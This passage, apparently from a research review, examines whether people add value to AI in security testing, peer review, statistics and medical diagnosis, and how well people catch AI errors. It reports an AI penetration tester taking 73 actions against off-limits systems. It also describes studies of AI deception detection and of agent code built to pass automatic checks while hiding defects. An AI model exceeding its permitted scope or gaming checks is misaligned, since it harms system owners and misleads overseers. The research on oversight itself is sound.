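The order of the AI's list helped only when there was a serious flaw to find. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful attempts, so an expert could have found it quickly. But the AI listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only six of those 21. An expert who trusted the top of the list might therefore reject a sound model.

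Other AI reports contained fewer false alarms, though these still took time to check. In the security study, the testers with AI submitted 411 findings, of which the experts accepted about 306 (74%). The testers without AI submitted 139, of which the experts accepted about 112 (81%). Precision was only slightly lower with AI, but the experts had three times as many findings to read. In *PRISM*, about 4% of Reviewer2's criticisms were invalid, compared with 16% of those from CycleReviewer, another AI system. Both figures are minimums, because the judge rejected so few criticisms. *PRISM* recommends that a person check the AI's list and predicts that this would raise recall of critical flaws without adding false alarms, but that prediction is untested.

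Human involvement may also have benefits that an answer key doesn't measure. Penetration testers have permission to attack only certain systems. In its solo run, the AI took 73 actions against off-limits systems. The testers without AI took eight such actions in total, and the testers with AI took 505, though four people accounted for most of those. Sixteen of the 20 testers with AI each took fewer than 73, so people seem to have restrained the AI in most cases, but not reliably.

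Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing. 85% said they would still want a person involved even if AI had the technical skill to do the whole job. The reason they chose most often was control over risks and boundaries, ahead of checking the results. This suggests that many testers value human involvement for more than the number of flaws it finds, though a survey can't show that people are good at keeping an AI within bounds.

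### Steady experts and unsteady AI

Good average performance can hide occasional severe errors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) returned to a 2016 competition entered by nine teams of statisticians with PhD-level expertise. Each team had to write one program that would estimate, for each of 7,700 datasets, how much a treatment had affected the people who received it. The organisers had simulated the results of treatment, so they knew the right answers.

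Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 separate programs:

- Eight did reasonably well.
- Four ran normally but did clearly worse than the experts' programs.
- Five produced extreme errors.
- Three didn't run.

Perrett and colleagues describe the best eight inconsistently, first comparing them with the middle of the 2016 field and later calling them "nearly as good as the best" at estimating the treatment's effect. The eight did less well at estimating uncertainty. Their 95% ranges were wider than those of most expert entries but contained the true answer less often.

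The experts' entries were much more consistent. Their typical error varied by only about 0.03 standard deviations of the outcome, while the two worst AI programs had typical errors of over 100 billion standard deviations. Anyone using a single AI program would have had a 40% chance of getting one of the good ones and a 40% chance of getting one that failed badly or didn't run.

A non-expert can notice that a program won't run or that an estimate is absurdly large. One of the five bad failures was less obvious, with a typical error of about three standard deviations. A statistician could have caught it by testing the program on simulated data, and could have automated that test for all 20 programs. Taking the median estimate of the 17 programs that ran would probably have helped too, because 12 of them had no extreme errors. Perrett and colleagues doubt that people catch such mistakes reliably,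 but they didn't test whether statisticians would have caught these.

An expert might have helped more before the AI started. The eight good programs used an existing software package for their main method, while the five that failed badly tried to build a different method from scratch. A statistician could have told the AI to use the package. Perrett and colleagues object that the better results would then reflect the statistician's knowledge, not the AI's. That is a fair objection to calling the AI an expert, but it supports the idea that an expert can improve an AI's work. Giving good instructions may sometimes help more than checking the output.

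AI isn't always this erratic. For each flawed prediction model, GPT-6 Astra, a later model, either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three. GPT-5 answered a set of questions about two of the cancer papers 30 times, and about 92% of its answers were consistent.

Experts' results are not always this consistent. Half of the security testers working without AI scored 13 or less, while one scored 158. The statisticians had chosen to enter a competition in their own specialism, so they were probably more alike than experts in general. Experts can also agree on a conclusion but differ on the reasons. At least two of the three cancer specialists chose the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, although they named different limitations.

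### One expert, an average expert or a panel

Whether the AI outperformed the security experts depends on which experts we compare it with. Working alone, the AI scored 76, which was almost three times the average for testers without AI and almost six times their median, but less than half the best tester's score. It had 22 findings, while the 20 testers without AI had 62 between them.

These comparisons suit different decisions. An organisation that would otherwise hire one tester, without knowing who is best, should compare the AI with an average or median tester. The best tester is a fair comparison only if the organisation could have identified that person beforehand. The top scorer among 20 people in a single test was probably helped by luck and may do less well next time. The group of 20 is the right comparison for an organisation that can pay for 160 hours of work instead of eight.

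A fair comparison between a panel of experts and an AI would give the AI several runs too. Together, the 20 testers with AI found 104 different weaknesses, almost five times as many as the AI found alone. The testers' varied instructions may have led the AI to weaknesses it would otherwise have missed, or 20 solo runs might have varied just as much. Running the AI alone 20 times would have helped to settle this, and it need not have cost much, since AI fees for the testers who used it were only about 5% of their pay.

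The choice of comparison matters just as much for the cancer papers. The models' written answers resembled individual specialists' answers about as closely as the specialists' answers resembled each other. But compared with the three specialists' combined answers, GPT-5's answers left something out in 67 of 75 cases. In 62 of the 75, they also included something that the paper supported but no specialist had mentioned. Many of the omissions were minor, but the models often failed to consider sample size or possible errors in the papers. Each specialist must also have left out a good deal of what the other two wrote, so these omissions don't make GPT-5 worse than one specialist.

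For peer review, we can estimate what a panel would find. Suppose a paper has three human reviewers, each of whom finds 31% of its critical flaws. If their misses are unrelated, together they will find:

1 − (1 − 0.31)³ ≈ 67%

The true figure could be higher. In *PRISM*, about 84% of the flaws that human reviewers raised were each raised by only one reviewer, so the reviewers overlapped little. If the same is true of critical flaws, three reviewers would together find between 70% and 80% of them. The overlap may be larger than it appears if the AI judge sometimes failed to recognise the same flaw in different words. Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws, so an AI that finds twice as many as one reviewer may find no more than three reviewers do together.

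A panel would also add more to the AI's list. Reviewer2 misses about 36% of the critical flaws. If a human reviewer's misses were unrelated to the AI's, one reviewer would find 31% of those, raising combined recall from 64% to about 75%. Three reviewers would raise it to about 88%. Both estimates are probably too high, because people and AI tend to miss some of the same problems. They also hold only if the reviewers work separately from the AI and nobody deletes a real flaw when merging the lists.

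## Experiments with doctors, AI and both together

The penetration-testing experiment measured people alone, people with AI and AI alone on the same task. Medicine has several randomised trials of this kind, partly because they are easier to run there. Many patients end up with a confirmed diagnosis, which researchers can use to score answers. Journals also publish difficult cases in writing. A doctor can work through several in an hour, and researchers can give an AI model the same text.

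In most of these trials, doctors do better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. They seem to add more when a fixed rule combines their answers with the AI's than when they make the final decision themselves.

### How researchers score written cases

A written case, or vignette, summarises a patient's symptoms, history, examination and test results. The doctor usually answers with a *differential diagnosis*, a list of possible diseases ordered from most to least likely. The simplest way to score the answer is to check whether the right disease is near the top of the list. If a doctor ranks it third, the answer counts as correct for "top-3" accuracy but not for "top-1" accuracy.

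Other trials give points for reasoning. Everett and colleagues, whose trial compared consulting the AI first with consulting it second, used a 19-point scale:

- 3 points for listing plausible diagnoses
- 12 points for the findings that support or oppose each one
- 2 points for the final diagnosis
- 2 points for the next steps, such as further tests

Two doctors graded each answer without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. Only the final diagnosis had a fixed right answer, and the graders used their own judgement for the rest. The scale also gives points for reasoning and for suggesting useful tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean the diagnosis was right in 90% of cases. A doctor who reasons perfectly about three plausible diseases, then picks the wrong one and suggests useless tests, still scores 15 out of 19, or 79%.

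### Two trials with the same cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

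GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated lead over the doctors working without it was 16 points, with a wide interval from 2 to 30. Doctors who had GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, even though it did much better than they did on the same cases. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

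Everett and colleagues reused the cases and the scoring, but changed how doctors worked with the AI. They told the doctors to paste the whole case into a customised GPT-4. The system then set out where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, against 75% with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. (The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who went first, not from a separate group.)

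Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the customised system, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. They are probably right in part, but two other things had changed. The whole case was pasted in, so doctors couldn't leave out a symptom that mattered. The doctors were also more used to AI, as only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

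The trial's summary gives AI alone a score of 90%, but that is a median, while the doctors' scores are means. The AI's mean was 87%, 2 points ahead of one group and 5 ahead of the other. The AI's lead isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the teams were as good as the AI. The AI's score comes from 30 answers, five for each of six cases, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction. The marking may also have lowered the AI's score, because the AI listed seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three.

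The AI helped most by preventing very poor answers. When doctors assessed a case before seeing the AI's view, seeing it improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12. At least one doctor also corrected the AI, which had stated that a patient had a fever. The doctor objected that the case didn't mention one, and the AI withdrew the claim, noting that the recorded temperature of 99.6°F was too low to count as a fever.

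### A stronger model and a larger gap

A newer model did much better than the doctors who used it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases. One group worked without AI. Doctors in the other group gave an answer, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

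| | What the score measures | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | reasoning (mean) | 75% | 85% or 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | right diagnosis in top three | 37% | 58% | 77% |

With GPT-5's help, the kidney doctors scored about 20 points higher than they had without it, but still about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone. Of the 178 answers where the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctors corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. Campagner and colleagues found the same imbalance in their clinical datasets, where doctors had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

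The figure of one in 69 may overstate how well the doctors resisted bad advice, because the 69 cases probably include some where GPT-5 was also right and there was no bad advice to resist.

The doctors in the AI group also started from a lower level, with 25% of their first answers right, compared with 37% in the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew a suggestion was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

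### Combining separate answers by rule

The doctors in these trials made the final decision. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead used a formula to combine answers that doctors and AI models had given separately. They used 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors, covering 2,133 cases on an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They also asked five AI models to each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

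A program first matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" would count as the same thing. The rule then has three steps:

1. Each list gives 1 point to its first choice, 1/2 to its second, 1/3 to its third, and so on.
2. The program multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate the source has been.
3. It adds up the points for each diagnosis and ranks the totals.

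Suppose that a patient is breathless because of a blood clot in the lung, and that two doctors and an AI, all with equal weight, give these answers:

| | First choice (1 point) | Second choice (1/2 point) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | blood clot | pneumonia |
| Doctor B | heart attack | blood clot |
| AI | asthma | blood clot |

The blood clot gets 2 points, the heart attack and asthma get 1 each, and pneumonia gets 1/2. The right answer wins even though two of the three put something else first, because those two chose different wrong diagnoses. If Doctor B and the AI had both put pneumonia first, it would have won with 2.5 points.

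Zöller and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and tested the rule on the rest. Whenever a group member got a training case right, its weight grew by the share of the group that got the case wrong, so members gained the most weight by being right when the others were wrong. All doctors shared one weight because many had answered only a few cases.

With one doctor and one AI, the weights limit what the doctor can change. Suppose the AI's weight is 1.5 and the doctor's is 1. The AI's first choice gets 1.5 points and its second gets 0.75. If the doctor's first choice is the AI's second, that disease rises to 1.75 points and takes the lead. If the doctor's first choice isn't on the AI's list, it gets 1 point and comes second. The doctor can therefore add a disease that the AI missed, which may be enough to prompt a test for it, but she can't remove the AI's first choice from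 the list.

Adding one doctor's list improved the results of every model, and even of all five models merged, although four of the five were more accurate than the average doctor. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in about 30% of those. That is an opportunity of about 10% of all cases. The risk was about 25%, since doctors left out the right diagnosis in 49% of cases and the best model had listed it in about half of those. (A doctor could enter a single diagnosis, while the models always gave five, so this comparison favours the models.)

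Adding a second model would have helped less than these figures suggest, because the models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. Merging lists from more doctors helped a good deal, and with five doctors the merged list left out the right diagnosis in only 22% of cases, a lower rate than the best model achieved alone.

This is good evidence for complementarity, but mostly with older AI. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, and adding a doctor's list improved the best of them least. It would probably improve a current model even less. Zöller and colleagues say the improvement is probably an upper bound on the benefit in real clinics, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. The improvement held across the five most common specialties in their data, which include cardiology and neurology.

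The rule might also have helped in the kidney trial. When it merges one doctor's answers with those of an AI given equal or greater weight, the AI's first choice always stays in the top three, so the doctor can't reject it by mistake. Bentegeac and colleagues recorded the doctors' answers before showing them GPT-5's suggestions. Merging those answers with GPT-5's by the rule would show whether the doctors knew enough to raise GPT-5's 77%, even though their own decisions lowered it.

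### How the AI explains itself

Doctors might use an AI's advice better if they could see the reasons for it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different forms:

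| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists tell good advice from bad, and their figures support this in comparison with the list of five. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, while those who saw the reasoning did so 30% of the time. A list of five may look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth possibility, much as an AI's list of hazards may narrow an engineer's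 search.

The comparison with the bare diagnosis is less convincing. Radiologists who saw wrong advice with little or no explanation repeated it 25% to 31% of the time, so the step-by-step reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting mistakes. They accepted correct advice somewhat more often with the reasoning, but they also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its answers more accurate.

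These effects are difficult to separate with so few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a bare diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and its errors weren't all on the same cases. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this leaves out the cases where the AI's help made more difference.

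The form of the advice can therefore change how much a doctor gains from it, although part of the change here came from the AI's accuracy rather than the doctor's understanding. None of the three forms produced complementarity, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

### Treatment decisions

Some people who accept that AI can diagnose well expect doctors to remain better at deciding what to do next. According to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), this involves choosing tests, taking account of the patient's preferences and the limits of the health system, and sometimes waiting to see how a disease develops. Researchers have studied these decisions much less than diagnosis, partly because good doctors can reasonably choose different plans.

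*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, one of the main trials and later published in *Nature Medicine*, found no sign that doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone. In the trial, 92 doctors worked on five cases, half of the doctors with GPT-4 and half with conventional resources alone. A panel of experts had agreed in advance on how to score the answers. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review of how clinicians use these models. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for some of the gain.

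Doctors using GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Unlike the doctors in the 2024 diagnosis trial, they didn't score far below the AI, but they didn't measurably improve on it either. The study used five cases, which is too few to rule out a small difference.

The trial by Everett and colleagues fits this pattern. AI helped most on the part of their scale that covers the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who answered first raised their score on that part by about 15 points after seeing the AI's output, and doctors who saw the AI's output first scored about 9 points higher than that. If choosing the next step were doctors' particular strength, the AI should have helped least there.

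These results apply to decisions about written cases, where doctors don't have to persuade a patient to take a drug or change the plan if the drug makes her ill. In practice, a doctor who knows that a patient won't return for a follow-up test may be right to choose a different treatment from the one an expert panel prefers.

### AI against doctors in emergency care

In a 2026 study in *Science*, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used the records of real emergency patients to test an OpenAI reasoning model at three moments between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at both diagnosis and decisions about care. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026)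 reports as the main result that the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

The emergency records came from 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research, a medical market-research company. If both percentages refer to all 76, the model was right for 51 patients and the doctors for 42. The nine-patient difference is encouraging for the AI, but chance could explain much of it.

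The model worked from written records. Nurses and doctors had already talked to the patients, examined them and decided what to write down, so "AI alone" here means an AI that reads other people's observations. The 67% also doesn't show whether a doctor could have improved on the model's answers.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Most tests give the AI all the relevant findings at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) instead used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which the AI or the doctor receives a finding only on request. The paper introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which coordinates a simulated panel of experts that proposes diagnoses, chooses questions and tests, and updates its ideas as the results arrive. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that MAI-DxO solved up to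 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 gives the doctors a fairer test. Park (2026), in the Korean news article *Better than Doctors*, reports these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without reference sources | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% |
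| Cases from US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

Allowing doctors to look things up, as they would at work, reduces the AI's lead on the journal cases from 61 points to 47. That is still a very large lead, but the doctors were general practitioners and general internists. In a hospital, specialists or a team of consultants would handle cases this hard, an objection that Park attributes to the news site TechCrunch. The journal cases are also very unusual, so the 36% figure doesn't show how often these doctors are right about ordinary patients. The emergency cases are probably closer to normal work, and on those the doctors did better and the AI slightly worse.

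MAI-DxO also chose cheaper sets of tests than the doctors did, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Cost matters in this kind of experiment because a system could otherwise raise its accuracy by ordering every available test.

These comparisons set MAI-DxO against doctors working without it, so they don't show whether a doctor could improve its answers. It got about 52 of the 304 journal cases wrong, and a specialist might have solved some of those. In the next test, at the hospital that took part in the emergency study, the system will help decide which patients in the waiting room need care most urgently.

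### Questioning and examining patients

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." A written case usually provides one, because someone has already asked the right questions, left out most of what didn't matter and recorded the important findings in medical language. Everett and colleagues note that this format may also favour AI models, which have probably learned from many similar texts.

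A doctor could add a lot to an AI's work by gathering information before the case is written up. She might notice that a patient who denies drinking smells of alcohol, or ask about a holiday that turns out to explain the fever. An experiment that starts from the written summary doesn't measure this contribution, but it does give the AI the information she gathered. One review of clinical studies, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, found that AI models outperformed people less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced.

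*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients, who answered only what the doctor asked. In about half of the consultations, a second AI system listened, suggested diagnoses and proposed further questions.

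Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors couldn't use other reference sources, so the benefit in ordinary practice might be smaller. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who hadn't seen it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Many of the doctors who saw the suggestion would have made the same mistake anyway, so automation bias can't account for the whole 56%. The radiologists who repeated GPT-4's wrong answers may also have reached some of them independently.

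The assistant received only the conversation, so its information depended on what the doctor asked. Its performance therefore can't be neatly separated from the doctor's, and a test of AI alone would need a system that questions the patient itself. Physical examination is even harder to simulate. In this experiment, a doctor who asked to examine the patient's abdomen was told the finding, even if she would not have felt the lump herself.

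## Experiments on people who check AI answers

Doctors in the diagnosis trials mostly erred by keeping their own wrong answers when the AI was right. In experiments outside medicine, people often make the opposite mistake and accept an AI's wrong answer. AI safety researchers ran many of these experiments to learn how well people can check AI systems for errors and harmful behaviour.

### A large test of checking

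Shi and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. For some questions, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user would prefer. The rest included cultural facts, puzzles and facts that are hard to find on the web.

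They used only datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were correct and on which a trial AI model scored below 70%. The 70% limit leaves room for people to help, but it also makes the AI look weaker than it would in much ordinary work. The 90% threshold still allows some wrong reference answers. For example, one answer says that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance, which Shi and colleagues call debatable.

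The raters were crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, not specialists. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. These panels answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of the questions, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so the oracle, which picks the correct answer whenever either has it, would score 78.0%.

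People were particularly good at spotting danger. On simple household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising harmless requests. It accepted 15 that people refused, and people accepted one that it refused.

### Two kinds of help

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of using AI to help the raters. In the first, Sonnet lists up to three likely answers with a short reason for each. The rater sees them in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in them, so she can't simply choose the answer Sonnet rated most likely.

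In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash breaks the question into smaller ones. It answers each one several times and uses the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. It fills in the high-confidence answers, which the rater can edit, and leaves the remaining questions for her to answer. Gemini then either breaks the unresolved parts down further or combines the answers into a final response for her to review.

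| Questions | Raters without help | With Sonnet's list | Raters without help | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the same AI got right by itself | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Those the same AI got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's list, the share of questions that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Even a perfect method of choosing between these raters' answers and Sonnet's would score only about 72%, instead of 78%.

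The subtasks still produced a small gain. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, raters with subtasks scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini and 64.6% for raters without help. The raters and Gemini were therefore complementary, although Sonnet alone scored 67.0%.

The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's list lowered it by 26 points on the hard-to-find facts. Sonnet wrote the lists without web search, so raters may have chosen from its guesses instead of looking up the answer.

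The comparison between raters with and without help is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that raters were randomly assigned to them. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so a few careful or careless raters could have affected that result. But a difference in ability wouldn't easily explain the main pattern. Better raters should do better whether the AI is right or wrong, whereas raters with help did better in one case and much worse in the other.

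### Why people repeat an AI's mistakes

Psychologists studied automation bias long before today's AI, including among pilots in highly automated cockpits. Shi and colleagues distinguish it from complacency, in which trusting a machine leads people to monitor it less closely, especially when they are busy.

Raters mostly chose Sonnet's preferred answer from its lists, even though they didn't know which one it was, so deference to a recommendation can't fully explain their choices. When that answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% on the questions about users' preferences. Guessing would have done better, because both kinds of question have only two possible answers.

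One deception question shows how this can happen. An AI assistant answers a question about a user's risk of an eating disorder in a way that assumes the user is male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it has no such information. In the reference answer, this is deceptive, and all three raters without help agreed. Sonnet's top answer was that the reply was truthful because the assistant didn't know the user's gender. Two of the three raters who saw that reason accepted it. The reason sounds sensible if you look only at the last message, so they may have found it convincing without deferring to the AI.

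Help can also direct raters' attention to the wrong things. On the questions about cultural facts, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters spent most of their time reviewing its answers. For a question about two replies to a worried user, Gemini generated two questions, about which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and chose the wrong reply for both. All three raters who had help agreed with Gemini, although all three without help had chosen the right reply.

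In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a more basic version of this problem. When their AI broke down a conversation in which an assistant might be acting suspiciously, it produced subtasks about the topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This kind of help brought no improvement on any of their three deception datasets.

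A third cause is giving the AI's advice about the same weight whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a checker switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of their disagreements. If *H* is her own accuracy and *A* is the AI's, her final accuracy is:

*H* + *s* × (*A* − *H*)

This always lies between *H* and *A*, so she can't beat the better of the two, however much she trusts the AI. To beat it, she has to switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

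The results suggest that the help pulled raters towards the AI's answer almost regardless of whether it was correct. With Sonnet's list, raters gave about 31% fewer wrong answers where Sonnet was right, but about 44% fewer right answers where it was wrong. With Gemini's subtasks, the reductions were about 52% and 40%. These figures compare different groups of people, so they don't show how often any one rater changed their mind.

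### Errors that don't look like errors

Checkers can also fail when they have no competing answer in mind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had the agent write code with a hidden defect that still passed the automatic checks. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

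Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most had tried to check the code, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily show this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would show it, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

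Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but the study can't show whether more time would have helped them find the defects they missed.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. They fixed only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

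Doctors in a trial at a children's emergency department also found some kinds of error much harder to spot than others. AI drafted the discharge summaries for 58 of the 117 children in the analysis, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the patient's record, but corrected only six of 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly.

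A doctor who has just treated a child may notice an invented symptom but miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it can look like an ordinary medical term. The doctors changed most of the drafts, so counting edits wouldn't reveal this weakness. None of the errors in the final records, with or without AI, was rated seriously consequential.

Neither set of results shows how often checkers damaged correct work. A Korean study of emergency discharge notes did compare edited AI drafts with unedited ones. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, graders gave the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, drafts edited by doctors 4.23, and notes written by doctors alone 4.03. The doctors may have deleted details they considered unnecessary, so a lower completeness score doesn't necessarily mean a note was worse.

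### Choosing by confidence

Routing avoids some of these problems because the person answers without seeing the AI's answer, and a rule then chooses between them. Shi and colleagues tested three rules based on confidence:

- Use whichever answer has the higher confidence.
- Use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below a set level.
- Predict from both confidence scores how likely each answer is to be right, and use the likelier one.

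They measured the AI's confidence in four ways, such as asking the AI how confident it was or checking whether five of its answers agreed. They also tried the rules on raters who had received help. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment to that measure and human-AI pairing, the best rule averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

This average favours the combinations, because Shi and colleagues chose the best rule for each one after seeing the test results. But the comparison was also strict, because the rules had to beat whichever source was better on each dataset, and a manager might not know in advance which source that would be. With all the test questions pooled, using the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unaided raters, gave 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. That is a gain of 0.9 points, while an oracle would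 have gained 12 points.

Confidence was a poor guide to who was right. If we pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

Adjusting an AI's confidence scores so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time doesn't ensure that the scores help people choose which answers to check. An AI that is right on 65% of questions could report 65% confidence every time. Its scores would be accurate on average, but they would be the same for right and wrong answers.

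Some of the most useful human corrections came where the AI was consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, the first rule missed 39 chances to correct Sonnet because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed. When the human raters were also unanimous, the rule broke the tie in Sonnet's favour. With Gemini, the third rule always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

A rule based on the form of the AI's answer might do better than a confidence rule on some tasks. Each question about cultural facts lists four statements to mark true or false, and usually only one is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and disagreed with the raters, the raters were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Using the human answer in those cases would have added 73 correct answers across 1,227 questions, or about six percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best confidence rule.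 But this pattern was noticed only after the results were in, and it depends on how the questions were written.

General rules about which questions suit people may not transfer easily. Shi and colleagues had another AI model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using patterns from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. On average, this did no better than having the AI answer every question.

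### When unsure answers are worth checking

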